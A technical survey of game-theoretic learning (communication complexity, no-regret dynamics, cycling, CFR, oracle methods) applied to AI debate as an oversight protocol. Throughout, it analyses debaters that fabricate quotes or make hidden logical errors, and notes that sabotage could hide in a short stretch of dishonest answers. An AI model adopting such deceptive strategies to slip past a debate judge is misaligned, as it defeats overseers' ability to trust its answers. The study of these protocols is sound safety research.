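Communication complexity limits how much a cleverer rule could shorten the long search. It is the number of bits that people who hold different parts of a problem must exchange to solve it, however much computing power each has. In an uncoupled game, each player starts with only its own payoffs and learns about the others' payoffs only through their moves. Each round conveys no more bits than it takes to name everyone's moves, so a lower bound on the bits needed gives a lower bound on rounds.

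Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, applied this to games with n players and two actions each. They used a known result that if two people each hold a subset of some collection, finding out whether the subsets overlap can take as many bits of communication as the collection has members. Hart and Mansour let the collection be all 2ⁿ combinations of moves and let each person control half of the players. Every player in a half earns 2 if the combination played is in that half's subset. If it isn't, two players in that half play matching pennies, a game in which one of them always wants to switch. A pure equilibrium therefore exists only if the two subsets overlap. With 30 players, finding out whether one exists takes more than a billion bits in the worst case, or at least 35 million rounds.

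Hart and Mansour also proved an exponential lower bound on the communication needed to reach an exact mixed equilibrium. Players can reach a correlated equilibrium, a weaker notion that allows coordinated play, with communication that grows only polynomially in n. The size of the payoff tables therefore doesn't explain why Nash equilibria require so much communication.

The proof of the bound for exact mixed equilibria uses a game whose equilibrium probabilities take exponentially many bits to write down. *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) notes that an approximate equilibrium does not need such precision, so the argument does not apply to it. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016) proved a bound for approximate equilibria in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*. For some constant ε, two players with N strategies each must exchange at least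 Nᶜ bits to find an ε-equilibrium, where c is a positive constant. With n players and two actions each, the bound is exponential in n. Both bounds hold for randomized rules and do not depend on unproved assumptions such as the hardness of PPAD.

Babichenko and Rubinstein split the information in a version of the end-of-line problem between two people, Alice and Bob. For each point, Alice holds long lists of bits and Bob holds positions in those lists. The bits at Bob's positions determine whether a line passes through the point and where it goes, so neither can follow a line alone. Babichenko and Rubinstein then represent the lines as a continuous function, much as Daskalakis and colleagues did, and build a game around it. The payoffs reward Bob for naming his positions correctly and Alice for stating the bits found there. At an approximate equilibrium, the two have therefore pooled the information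 needed to compute the function, and their strategies reveal the end of a line.

Göös and Rubinstein later raised the two-player bound to nearly N², according to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*. A payoff table has N² entries, so for a small enough constant ε the players can do little better than use their moves to communicate all their payoffs. A larger ε can require much less communication. Babichenko and Rubinstein cite a protocol for ε of about 0.382 in which the number of bits is only polynomial in log N.

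### An obstacle that full information does not remove

Some difficulties remain even when players know everyone's payoffs. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) allows the learning rule to use all the payoffs and requires only that it be deterministic, continuous and memoryless, so that the players' current mixed strategies determine what happens next.

Milionis and colleagues also need a definition of convergence that excludes cycles. A point is chain recurrent if the rule, helped by arbitrarily small nudges, can bring the players back to it. A theorem Charles Conley proved in the 1970s implies that the players always approach the chain recurrent points. Milionis and colleagues require these points to be exactly the Nash equilibria, and they give a game in which no rule can meet this condition. Whatever the rule, some starting points lead to a cycle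 or to a point that is not an equilibrium, or the players leave an equilibrium they had reached.

The game is a variant of rock-paper-scissors with three strategies per player, and its equilibria form a six-sided loop. The loop has a hole, but the space of all strategy pairs does not. Similarly, a disc has no hole but its rim does, and no continuous motion can push every point of the disc out to the rim while keeping the rim points fixed, because some neighboring points would have to end up on separate parts of the rim. Milionis and colleagues use a measure of shape called the Conley index to show that a similar mismatch keeps some paths away from the loop of equilibria.

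This game is degenerate, meaning its payoffs contain numerical coincidences that almost no game has. For non-degenerate games, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that meets their condition, but their method takes exponential time unless P equals PPAD.

The obstacle also applies to approximate equilibria, and in a wider set of games. If we change the payoffs slightly, the new games need not be degenerate, but for ε up to about 0.09 no rule has the whole set of their ε-equilibria as its chain recurrent points. A rule can still reach one exact equilibrium in such a game, which is also an ε-equilibrium.

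*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) shows how much the theorem depends on its strict definition of convergence. A rule that picks one equilibrium and moves the players straight towards it converges in every game, including the degenerate one. The theorem excludes this rule because it moves players away from the other equilibria on the loop. The rule's practical problem is the computation each step requires. A single step determines a line through the chosen equilibrium, and the paper gives a fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium on a given line. If steps were easy to compute, equilibria would be too, and P would equal PPAD.

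Biggar and colleagues conjecture more generally that P equals PPAD if any rule that converges in all games takes only polynomial time per step. Known hardness results do not settle this, because such a rule could take exponentially many steps. Biggar and colleagues prove part of the conjecture. They show that if a rule has a progress measure that falls at every step until the players reach an equilibrium, and both the rule and the measure are easy to compute, then PPAD equals CLS, which complexity theorists believe to be smaller. They also show that black-box reductions, the usual way of proving such results, are unlikely to settle the full conjecture.

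### Is self-play uncoupled?

Many oversight proposals train one model to play both sides of a debate. Both sides share its weights, so an update that rewards a successful attack by the critic also changes how the model argues as the proposer. The proposer's strategy therefore depends on the critic's rewards, so the training is not uncoupled in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense. The theorems about uncoupled rules do not strictly apply to it, even if the debate is general-sum.

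That gives little reason for optimism. One role's rewards influence the other only as a side effect of how the network stores its skills, and nothing steers that influence towards an equilibrium. If the model kept the two roles in separate parts of its weights, each part would learn only from its own rewards, and the training would be uncoupled again. The model's ability to predict what its copy will say doesn't help much either, because the theorems already assume that players can see each other's strategies, though not each other's payoffs. The PPAD results still apply to general-sum games, since they assume that the algorithm can read both payoff tables.

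The zero-sum rule gives the debaters more useful information than shared weights do. Because their chances of winning add up to one, each debater's payoffs determine the other's. Hart and Mas-Colell's proof changes one player's payoffs and leaves another's alone, which is impossible here. They note that some uncoupled rules converge to equilibrium in all two-player zero-sum games. The communication bounds don't apply either, because a debater with enough computing power could work out the equilibrium from its own payoff table without communicating. All of this also holds for two separately trained debaters, since it doesn't depend on shared weights.

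The topological obstacle does not arise in zero-sum debate either, because the set of equilibria is convex and so has no holes. Each debater's equilibrium strategies are the solutions of a linear program, so any mixture of two of them is also an equilibrium strategy. Any equilibrium strategy for one debater also forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. Milionis and colleagues list several algorithms that provably converge in zero-sum games, such as optimistic mirror descent, although many standard learning rules cycle.

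The theorems become relevant again if the debaters' rewards stop adding up to a constant. This could happen if developers penalized only the proposer for long answers, or rewarded both debaters for seeming honest. If the debaters were trained separately, neither would know what the other was rewarded for. If the added rewards and penalties are small, the debaters can still reach an approximate equilibrium by ignoring them and learning the zero-sum game.

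## What do no-regret learners converge to?

Players who know only their own payoffs aren't guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, but each can ensure it does almost as well as its best single strategy in hindsight. If they all do this, their average play over training approaches a weaker kind of equilibrium in any game, and a Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. Their strategies at the end of training can still be far from equilibrium.

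### Regret and the Hedge algorithm

A player's regret, also called external regret, is how much more it would have earned by playing the best fixed strategy against the moves its opponents made. Its swap regret is how much more it would have earned under the best rule for replacing every use of one strategy with another. Suppose that over 100 rounds of the three-by-two debate, the proposer fabricates a quote in the 50 rounds when the critic attacks quotes, and makes a logical error in the 50 rounds when the critic attacks logic. It earns 0.2 per round, or 20 in total. The best fixed strategy, honesty, would have earned 60, so its regret is 40. Making a logical error each time it fabricated a quote, and fabricating a quote each time it made a logical error, would have earned 90, so its swap regret is 70.

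Regret uses a fixed strategy as the benchmark because no player can expect to match the best choice in every round. Blum and Mansour also show in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* that a player who doesn't randomise can't guarantee low regret. An opponent who can predict the player's choices can make the player lose every round, even though one of the player's N strategies would have lost at most 1/N of the rounds.

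Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, analyse a randomised rule that guarantees low regret, essentially their earlier Hedge algorithm, also known as multiplicative weights. Every strategy starts with weight 1, and the player chooses each strategy with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the player learns what every strategy would have lost, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies each weight by (1 − η) raised to the power of that loss, where the learning rate η is a small positive number.

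In the debate, a proposer's loss is its chance of losing. The proposer starts with probability 1/3 on each answer. If the critic attacks quotes and η = 0.1, the weights fall to 0.959 for honesty, 0.919 for a fabricated quote and 0.990 for a logical error. The new probabilities are 33.4%, 32.1% and 34.5%, respectively.

The proof of the regret bound tracks the total weight. Let F be the player's total expected loss over T rounds and L the total loss of the best fixed strategy.

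- Each round shrinks the total weight by a factor of at most 1 − η times the player's expected loss in that round. After T rounds the total is therefore at most N·e^(−ηF).
- The total is at least the weight of the best strategy, (1 − η)^L, which is at least e^(−(η + η²)L) if η is at most 1/2.
- Comparing the two gives F − L ≤ ηL + (ln N)/η ≤ ηT + (ln N)/η.

Setting η = √(ln N / T) makes the regret at most 2√(T ln N), so the average regret per round is at most 2√(ln N / T), which goes to zero as T grows. Bringing this bound below 0.01 takes about 44,000 rounds for a player with three strategies and about 276,000 for a player with 1,000. The number of rounds grows slowly with N, but the player must update every weight in every round, which is impossible when the strategies are all the texts a model could write.

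### Coarse correlated and correlated equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently. In a correlated equilibrium (CE), their choices can depend on each other, as if a mediator drew a combination of strategies from a known distribution and told each player only its own part. The distribution is a CE if no player expects to gain by departing from its part after learning it. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if no player expects to gain by committing to one fixed strategy before learning its part, though a player might still gain by departing after learning it.

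Low regret leads to a CCE almost by definition. Suppose the mediator picks a training round at random and draws each player's strategy from the mixture that player used in that round. A player who follows the mediator earns its average payoff over training. If it commits to strategy k instead, it earns what k would have earned on average against the same opponents. Its gain from committing to k is therefore its average regret for not having played k. So if every player's average regret is at most ε, no player can gain more than ε by committing in advance, and average play is an ε-approximate CCE.

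The argument for a CE differs in one step, because a player sees its recommended action before deciding whether to follow it. It can follow a plan such as "play honestly whenever the mediator says to fabricate a quote", and the most it can gain from such a plan is exactly its average swap regret. If every player's average swap regret is at most ε, average play is an ε-approximate CE.

Blum and Mansour show how to turn any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret. The player runs one copy of the algorithm for each strategy, and copy i learns what to play in place of strategy i. In each round, the player chooses a mixture that stays the same when every strategy is replaced as its copy recommends, then gives copy i the losses multiplied by the probability of strategy i. The player's swap regret is then at most the sum of the copies' external regrets, which is of order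 √(TN log N) for N strategies over T rounds. A player with 1,000 strategies therefore needs about 1,000 times as many rounds to reach a given average swap regret as to reach the same average external regret.

Later algorithms reduce this dependence on N. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) lists a 2023 bound on swap regret of order T·log log N / log T. Ignoring constants, the number of rounds needed to bring average swap regret down to ε grows as (log N)^(1/ε), which is far better when N is huge but becomes enormous when ε is small.

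A CCE can be very different from a CE. In the following game, both players have the same four strategies, and the table gives the row player's payoffs.

| | A | B | A′ | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| B | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | 1 |
| A′ | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| B′ | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

A′ earns 0.1 more than A whatever the opponent does, and B′ earns 0.1 more than B, so A and B are strictly dominated. Suppose the mediator tells both players to choose A half the time and both to choose B the other half. If both comply, each earns 1. A player who instead commits to A′ while the opponent complies earns 1.1 when the opponent plays A and 0 when it plays B, or 0.55 on average, and B′ does no better. The mediator's plan is therefore a CCE, even though it uses only dominated strategies. It is not a CE, because a player told to choose A gains 0.1 by choosing A′. *No-regret Dynamics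 and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) gives a game of this kind with slightly different numbers.

Hedge would not end up there. Each round, it multiplies the weight of A relative to A′ by the same factor below 1, so the probability of playing A goes to zero. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that a large class of no-regret rules eliminates dominated strategies, but some other low-regret rules do not. For example, two players could alternate between A and B together, each switching to Hedge as soon as the other breaks the pattern. Each would have low regret against any opponent, but together they would play dominated strategies forever. In an oversight game that isn't zero-sum, a developer who knows only that both models have low regret can't rule out this kind of play.

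Average play may also never settle. In Shapley's version of rock-paper-scissors, a win earns 1 and a loss or tie earns 0, so the game is not zero-sum. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that under the class of no-regret rules they study, the players' average strategies approach either the game's only Nash equilibrium or a six-sided loop around it.

### Why averages reach equilibrium in zero-sum games

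In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low external regret, their average strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium. Suppose the proposer and the critic each have an average regret of at most ε. Let x̄ and ȳ be their mixed strategies averaged over all rounds, u(x, y) the proposer's payoff, and v the proposer's average payoff over training.

- No fixed strategy would have earned the proposer more than v + ε. Its payoff against ȳ is the average of its payoffs against the critic's mixtures in each round, so the most it can earn against ȳ is v + ε.
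- By the same reasoning, the critic can't hold x̄ below v − ε.

The payoff u(x̄, ȳ) lies between v − ε and v + ε, so neither player can gain more than 2ε by changing strategy alone, and the average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium. The second step of the proof requires the game to be zero-sum, so that any gain for the critic is a loss for the proposer.

Freund and Schapire's 1996 paper gives a short proof of von Neumann's theorem in which a Hedge learner plays against an opponent who always plays a best response. Buzaglo and colleagues credit the result for two learners to Freund and Schapire's later article, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). Farina's lecture notes, *Learning in games* (2023), prove it in the form given here.

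In the three-by-two debate, Hedge's bound guarantees that the exploitability of the proposer's average strategy is at most 0.01 after about 176,000 rounds, which limits dishonest answers to a fifth. Because the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, guaranteeing at most 1% dishonest answers would take about 70 million rounds.

These results concern the average over training. A developer who trains two models against each other normally keeps the last version of each, and the theorem does not guarantee that those versions are good.

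### Cycling

Matching pennies shows how far learners' final strategies can be from equilibrium. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both play heads with probability 1/2. Let x and y be the first and second players' probabilities of heads. When x is above 1/2, the second player shifts towards tails. Once y falls below 1/2, the first player also shifts towards tails. When x then falls below 1/2, the second player shifts back towards heads.

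If both players run Hedge in continuous time, with infinitely small steps, the product x(1 − x)·y(1 − y) stays constant. Starting from x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, the players move to (0.5, 0.2), then (0.2, 0.5), then (0.5, 0.8), and back to the start. Over a full loop, x and y both average 0.5, which is the equilibrium. But when x is 0.8, a second player who always chooses tails wins 80% of the time.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove that this happens in many zero-sum games besides matching pennies. They consider rules, including Hedge and a form of gradient ascent, in which each player maximises its accumulated payoffs minus a penalty that keeps its strategy mixed. If the game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their strategies, then from almost every starting point, play returns infinitely often to points arbitrarily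 close to where it began. Changing the penalty doesn't prevent this, even if the two players use different ones.

With a fixed step size, each step follows a straight line along the tangent of the loop, measured in accumulated payoffs, so it lands slightly outside the loop. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that Hedge players move away from an equilibrium of this kind and towards the boundary of the strategy space, where at least one strategy has probability zero. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) finds that the strategies still diverge from the equilibria when players sample their moves, as in real training, and use fixed learning rates.

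Learners can cycle without returning to dishonesty. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that when some strategies appear in no equilibrium, players learning in continuous time end up cycling only among strategies that appear in some equilibrium. So if every equilibrium of a debate is honest, dishonest strategies die out, and any remaining cycles are among honest ones.

The three-by-two debate shows how quickly this can happen. Relative entropy measures how far apart two probability distributions are, so it can measure each player's distance from the equilibrium in which the proposer is honest and the critic tosses a coin. Under continuous-time Hedge, the sum of the two distances falls at a rate of 0.05η times the proposer's probability of dishonesty. If both players begin with equal weights, the sum starts at ln 3, about 1.1, and it can't fall below zero. However long training lasts, the expected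 number of dishonest rounds is therefore at most 22/η, or 2,200 when η is 0.01. The 0.05 is the difference in the proposer's payoff between honest and flawed answers against that critic, so this limit would double if the judge penalised dishonesty half as much.

The critic also stops drifting in this model, because its weights change only while the proposer is sometimes dishonest. But training noise could still shift an indifferent critic's weights.

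### Optimistic methods

Optimistic methods change the update so that the last strategy also converges. They count the most recent payoffs twice, using the extra copy as a forecast of the next round's payoffs. In matching pennies, each player then reacts to where its opponent is heading, so play spirals in towards the equilibrium instead of away from it.

Optimism also speeds up the convergence of average strategies to equilibrium in zero-sum games, from a rate of 1/√T with ordinary Hedge to 1/T with optimistic Hedge. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (2025) reports that the 1/T rate is the best possible for a broad class of uncoupled rules, up to a factor logarithmic in the number of strategies.

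Results for the last strategy are weaker. Daskalakis and Panageas proved in 2019 that optimistic Hedge converges if the equilibrium is unique and the learning rate is small. Wei and colleagues later showed that the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round, but that factor depends on the smallest nonzero probability in the equilibrium. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024) proves that a better analysis cannot remove this dependence. For any small δ, there is a game with two strategies per player in which optimistic Hedge is still a constant distance from equilibrium after 1/δ rounds, measured by what the players could gain by changing strategy.

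When their game is recast as a debate with δ = 0.01, the proposer chooses between a safe answer and a risky one. The safe answer wins 49% of the time against the critic's first attack and 50% against its second. The risky answer always beats the first attack and loses to the second. At equilibrium, the proposer gives the safe answer 99% of the time and the critic uses the two attacks almost equally often.

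Early in training the critic mostly uses the second attack, so the proposer learns to play safe. The first attack is then better for the critic, but only by 0.01 per round, so the critic shifts towards it very slowly. Meanwhile, the safe answer builds up a lead over the risky one. When the critic reaches the equilibrium mixture, the proposer should start to take risks, but this lead keeps it playing safe for many more rounds. The critic keeps shifting past the equilibrium until it uses the first attack nearly always, when a risky answer would win about twice as often as the safe one.

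Optimistic gradient descent-ascent avoids the problem because it adjusts the probabilities directly. No probability can exceed 1, so an answer that the proposer already gives all the time can't build up any further lead. The method's last strategy approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T in every game of a given size, but the constant grows polynomially with the number of strategies, whereas Hedge's regret grows only logarithmically. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* cites matching lower bounds, so the last strategy can't approach equilibrium as fast as the average does.

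The behaviour of optimistic Hedge is still not fully understood. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) calls a quantitative account of its last strategy "surprisingly elusive" even for two-player zero-sum games.

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) instead converts methods whose averages converge into methods whose last strategies converge. In a game with a payoff table, each player can simply play the running average of the mixtures that the original method would have used, so the last strategy played is the original method's average. Payoffs against an average are averages of payoffs, so the player can recover the payoffs that the original method needs for its next update by subtracting the previous round's running total from the current one.

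### Keeping an average of neural networks

That conversion requires a player to average its strategies, which is easy when a strategy is a list of probabilities and hard when it is a neural network. Suppose one saved version of the critic network attacks only quotes and the next attacks only logic. Their average attacks quotes half the time and logic half the time, and it has zero exploitability in the three-by-two debate, while either version alone has an exploitability of 0.3.

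A learner can play the average exactly by storing the versions and picking one at random at the start of each debate. The choice must hold for the whole debate, since switching versions at every word would produce arguments that no single version would make. A random sample of the versions is enough to approximate the average, by the same reasoning as Lipton and colleagues' short lists. In a game with 1,000 strategies per player, some sample of about 350 versions raises the opponent's best payoff by at most 0.1. The required sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies, so it becomes very large when the strategies are long texts.

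Averaging the versions' weights gives a single network, but a network's behaviour is not a linear function of its weights. The averaged network might not attack quotes half the time, or make good attacks of either kind, and the theorem does not apply to it.

A developer could instead train a new network to imitate the stored versions. The total variation distance between two distributions over complete responses is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses. If the new network's distribution is at distance τ from the true average, its exploitability is at most τ higher than the average's. An imitation that loses only the rare attacks could still do harm if those attacks deter a rare kind of lie.

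In Buhl and colleagues' safety case, debate training continues during deployment. Nobody needs to combine the networks in that setting, because the answers users receive are the sequence of play itself. If both debaters keep their regret low over the deployment period, the bound on the average proposer is also a bound on the fraction of dishonest answers given in that period. This would help with harms that add up slowly over many answers, but much less with sabotage that needs only a few dishonest ones, because those could all come in one stretch.

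## Why do fast zero-sum methods fail when a move is a text?

Linear programming and Hedge are fast relative to the size of a game's payoff table. When each row is a text, the table is too large to write down, and an algorithm that spends even one step on each row cannot finish a single pass. In the short talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) treats debate as a game with perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies and says that none of the algorithms in his own book on the subject are useful for it.

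### Counting the moves

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and each debater makes one 500-token statement without seeing the other's. The number of possible statements, N, is 50,000⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²³⁴⁹. The natural logarithm of N is only about 5,410.

Hedge's regret depends on that logarithm, so it needs only a modest number of rounds. The bound from the previous section, 2√(ln N / T), falls to 0.05 after 8.7 million rounds. A sharper analysis of the same algorithm gives √(ln N / (2T)), which falls to 0.05 after about 1.1 million. Doubling the length of the statements only doubles the number of rounds.

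Each round takes too long, however, because Hedge updates all N weights. A computer that updated 10¹⁸ weights per second would need about 10²³³¹ seconds for one round. Most of the N texts are gibberish, and many of the rest make the same point, but excluding them doesn't help enough. Even if only two continuations made sense after each token, there would still be about 10¹⁵⁰ statements.

Hedge also needs many more rounds if the critic reads the proposer's statement before replying. A pure strategy for the critic is then a plan with a reply to every possible statement. With N possible statements and N possible replies, there are Nᴺ such plans. The number of rounds Hedge needs grows with the logarithm of this count, which is N ln N, so it would need more than N rounds. Methods designed for game trees avoid treating each whole plan as a separate strategy.

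### Methods that walk the game tree

The sequence form writes a sequential game as a linear program with one variable for each sequence of a player's own moves, instead of one for each complete plan. The program grows in proportion to the game tree. For example, a critic who hears one of 1,000 statements and has 1,000 possible replies has 10³⁰⁰⁰ plans but only a million pairs of statement and reply.

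When a game tree is too large to solve with a linear program, researchers typically use variants of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), according to *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018). CFR runs a no-regret learner at every decision point. Each learner scores an action by its expected payoff from that point, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent's play lead there. A player's total regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its decision points. So if every learner's average regret approaches zero, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game.

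The usual local learner is regret matching, which plays each action with probability proportional to its accumulated regret and ignores negative ones. With regrets of 4, 1 and −3 for three actions, it plays the first 80% of the time, the second 20% and the third never. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes three changes that turn CFR into a faster method, CFR+, which it credits to a hobbyist, Oskari Tammelin:

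- CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero after each round, so the third action returns to use as soon as it starts doing well.
- The players update in alternation.
- The average strategy gives later rounds more weight, in proportion to their number.

CFR+ is often at least ten times faster than CFR, but *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* finds that it does relatively poorly when some actions are mistakes that greatly reduce a player's payoff.

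*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) reported that CFR+ had "essentially weakly solved" two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. A weak solution is a strategy that achieves the game's value from the opening position. "Essentially" refers to a small remaining error, which would let a perfect opponent win about one big blind, the larger of the two forced bets, per thousand hands. The game has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, according to *Solving zero-sum extensive-form games with arbitrary payoff uncertainty models* (2019). The computation used 4,800 processors for 68 days, or about 900 core-years, and compression cut the storage from 262 tebibytes to 10.9.

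The computation used on limit hold'em would cover only very short texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token texts, and limit hold'em has about that many decision points. No-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets, has more than 10¹⁶⁰, roughly the number of 34-token texts. Programs have beaten professionals at no-limit hold'em without solving it.

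Treating each token as a separate move doesn't shrink the tree, because every possible beginning of a statement is its own decision point. If the debaters speak in turn and hide nothing from each other, neither needs to randomise, and a program can solve the game without CFR by working backwards from the judge's verdicts. But it would have to consider every pair of statements, about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ in all.

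### Short lists of statements

A good mixed strategy need not use all N texts. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* (1994), prove that a player can come within ε of the game's value by picking uniformly from a list of k strategies, possibly with repeats. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent has c pure strategies, k = ln(c) / (2ε²) is enough. For 500-token statements and ε = 0.05, that is about 1.1 million statements, or 540 million tokens, which would fit on a memory stick. The proof uses the same kind of sampling argument as Lipton and colleagues' short lists.

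Lipton and Young also consider a player who chooses from its list after seeing the opponent's move, as a critic does after reading the proposer's answer. A list of ln(c) / ln(1 + ε) attacks is then enough. With ε = 0.05, a list of about 111,000 attacks would include, for every possible answer, one that holds the proposer to within 5% of the value of the simultaneous-move game.

Neither result helps a developer find the list. The proof samples from an optimal strategy, which the developer doesn't have. There are about Nᵏ candidate lists, a number with 2.5 billion digits, and checking one of them means finding the strongest of N replies to it. If an algorithm can look up any single payoff, Lipton and Young place the search in a class called Σ₂ᴾ. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some short object, here a list, withstands every possible short challenge, here a reply. Complexity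 theorists believe the class contains problems harder than any in NP.

### What exact best responses can do

A language model can often write a strong reply to an argument without comparing all possible replies. Theorists model this ability as an optimization oracle, a subroutine assumed to return a best response in one step. A pure optimization oracle takes the opponent's past moves, or any mixture of moves, and returns the strategy that would have earned the most against them.

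Oracles of this kind give only a limited speedup. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, consider zero-sum games with N strategies per player, where an algorithm can look up any single payoff or call a best-response oracle for either player in constant time. Their method finds an ε-equilibrium in time of order √N / ε², up to logarithmic factors, while algorithms without the oracle need time proportional to N. It samples about √N strategies at random, one of which probably ranks near the top, and from there follows each strategy that becomes the best in hindsight.

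They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. For 500-token statements, √N is about 10¹¹⁷⁵, so the problem remains impossible in practice even though the oracle makes it vastly easier.

The proof hides the equilibrium at the top of a hill:

1. Each strategy is a string of bits with a secret height. Two strings are neighbours if they differ in one bit, and only one string, the peak, is at least as high as all its neighbours.
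2. Both players name a string, and the higher one wins outright. If both name the peak, the payoff is 1/4 or 3/4, depending on whether the peak's height is even or odd.
3. Both players naming the peak is therefore an equilibrium, with no randomisation needed. Anyone who can estimate the value of the game closely enough learns whether the peak's height is even or odd.
4. Against a mixture that leaves out the peak, any string higher than everything in the mixture is a best response. The oracle can always return one that is a neighbour of a string already in the mixture, so each call reveals only one step up the hill.

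Earlier work on local search by Aldous and Aaronson showed that finding whether the peak's height is even or odd takes about √N looks at the hill, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can solve the game faster, because it would then beat that bound. The same limit applies, at least in the worst case, to methods that build up a game by adding best responses one at a time.

The hard game depends on the oracle breaking ties unhelpfully. The peak is also a best response to every mixture that leaves it out, but the oracle returns a string only one step up. If it picked at random among all the higher strings, each call would typically skip a large part of the climb, and the oracle would reach the peak in about ln N calls on average, or roughly 5,400.

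### Adding noise

The smooth optimization oracle chooses randomly among good replies. It adds a random number to each strategy's total payoff against the opponent's past moves, then returns the strategy with the highest sum. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies it to games whose moves are texts, using an existing algorithm called Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader. The player calls the oracle once per round and plays what it returns. Its expected regret is of order √(T ln N), the same order as Hedge's.

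If the noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, and the totals are scaled by the learning rate, each strategy wins the noisy comparison with exactly the probability that a standard version of Hedge would give it. The oracle therefore samples from Hedge's mixture without storing the N weights. When both debaters in a zero-sum game play this way, the number of calls needed for their average strategies to get close to an equilibrium grows with ln N.

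The lower bound still matters because it implies that no algorithm can always simulate a smooth oracle with a few exact best responses and payoff lookups. Such an algorithm could solve the hill game quickly, which Hazan and Koren rule out. To apply the guarantee to debate, one must therefore argue that a language model provides the noise as well as the best response.

Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm for games that are not zero-sum. It uses internal regret, which measures what a player would have gained by always replacing one particular strategy with another. Low internal regret means little by itself when N is huge, because a player who picks texts uniformly at random uses each one so rarely that no single replacement would gain much. The algorithm therefore keeps both kinds of regret low, using an oracle that returns the best replacement rule instead of the best text. In each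 round it averages many noisy answers and solves a small linear program over the texts they mention. By the paper's formula, a run of a million rounds with a 5% chance of failure needs about 17 million oracle calls per round. Hazan, who worked on the paper, said in his talk that the algorithm was "not yet practical".

### The debate experiment

Chen and colleagues tested whether noise helps in debates between language models. They drew 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. GPT-3.5-turbo-16k played both debaters and the judge. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the passage. After each of up to five rounds, the judge stated the probability that each answer was correct and either voted or asked for another round.

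In the control condition, every model always chose its most likely next token. One variation added random noise (standard deviation 0.2) to the judge's probabilities before each debater saw them. Another had the debaters sample their words at a temperature of 0.8, so they sometimes chose less likely words. A third combined the two. All three raised the share of correct verdicts, and the combination raised it most (p = 0.045). The judge also abstained less often (p = 0.035).

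This is weak evidence that noise helps. The test was one-tailed, and a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.09. The experiment also compared three noisy conditions with the control, which makes a chance result below 0.05 more likely.

The experiment provides even less evidence about the theorem. The algorithm plays the same game many times, keeps a record of the opponent's moves and responds to the whole record. In the experiment, each question had a single short debate, no model was trained, and nobody measured regret or exploitability. Sampling at a higher temperature adds randomness to each word, whereas the smooth oracle adds it to the total payoff of each complete text and then finds the best text. The debaters could not choose which answer to defend, so the results can't show whether a debater who had the choice would learn to be honest.

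### Games with a small hidden core

If only a few strategies are any good, an algorithm might find them and ignore the rest. Buzaglo and colleagues assume that each player has an unknown set of r good strategies. Whatever the opponent does, a strategy in this set earns at least 1 and any other strategy earns at most ρ, a constant below 1. One example they give is the set of all grammatically correct sentences.

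The algorithm keeps a list of candidate strategies, starting with an arbitrary one. For each strategy on the list, it finds the best response to the opponent's past moves, giving more weight to rounds in which the player was likely to use that strategy, and adds this response to the list. A strategy outside the hidden set is never a best response, because any member of the set would earn more, so the list grows by at most r strategies. A learner with low swap regret plays strategies from the list and restarts whenever the list grows. A second learner runs Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader over all N strategies in case there is no hidden set.

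Buzaglo and colleagues claim their algorithm has swap regret of order √(T r³ log r) if a hidden set exists, and external regret of order √(T log N) in every game. With a smooth oracle, its time per round does not depend on N. The earlier algorithm of Chen and colleagues handled hidden sets well only when strategies outside them earned almost nothing.

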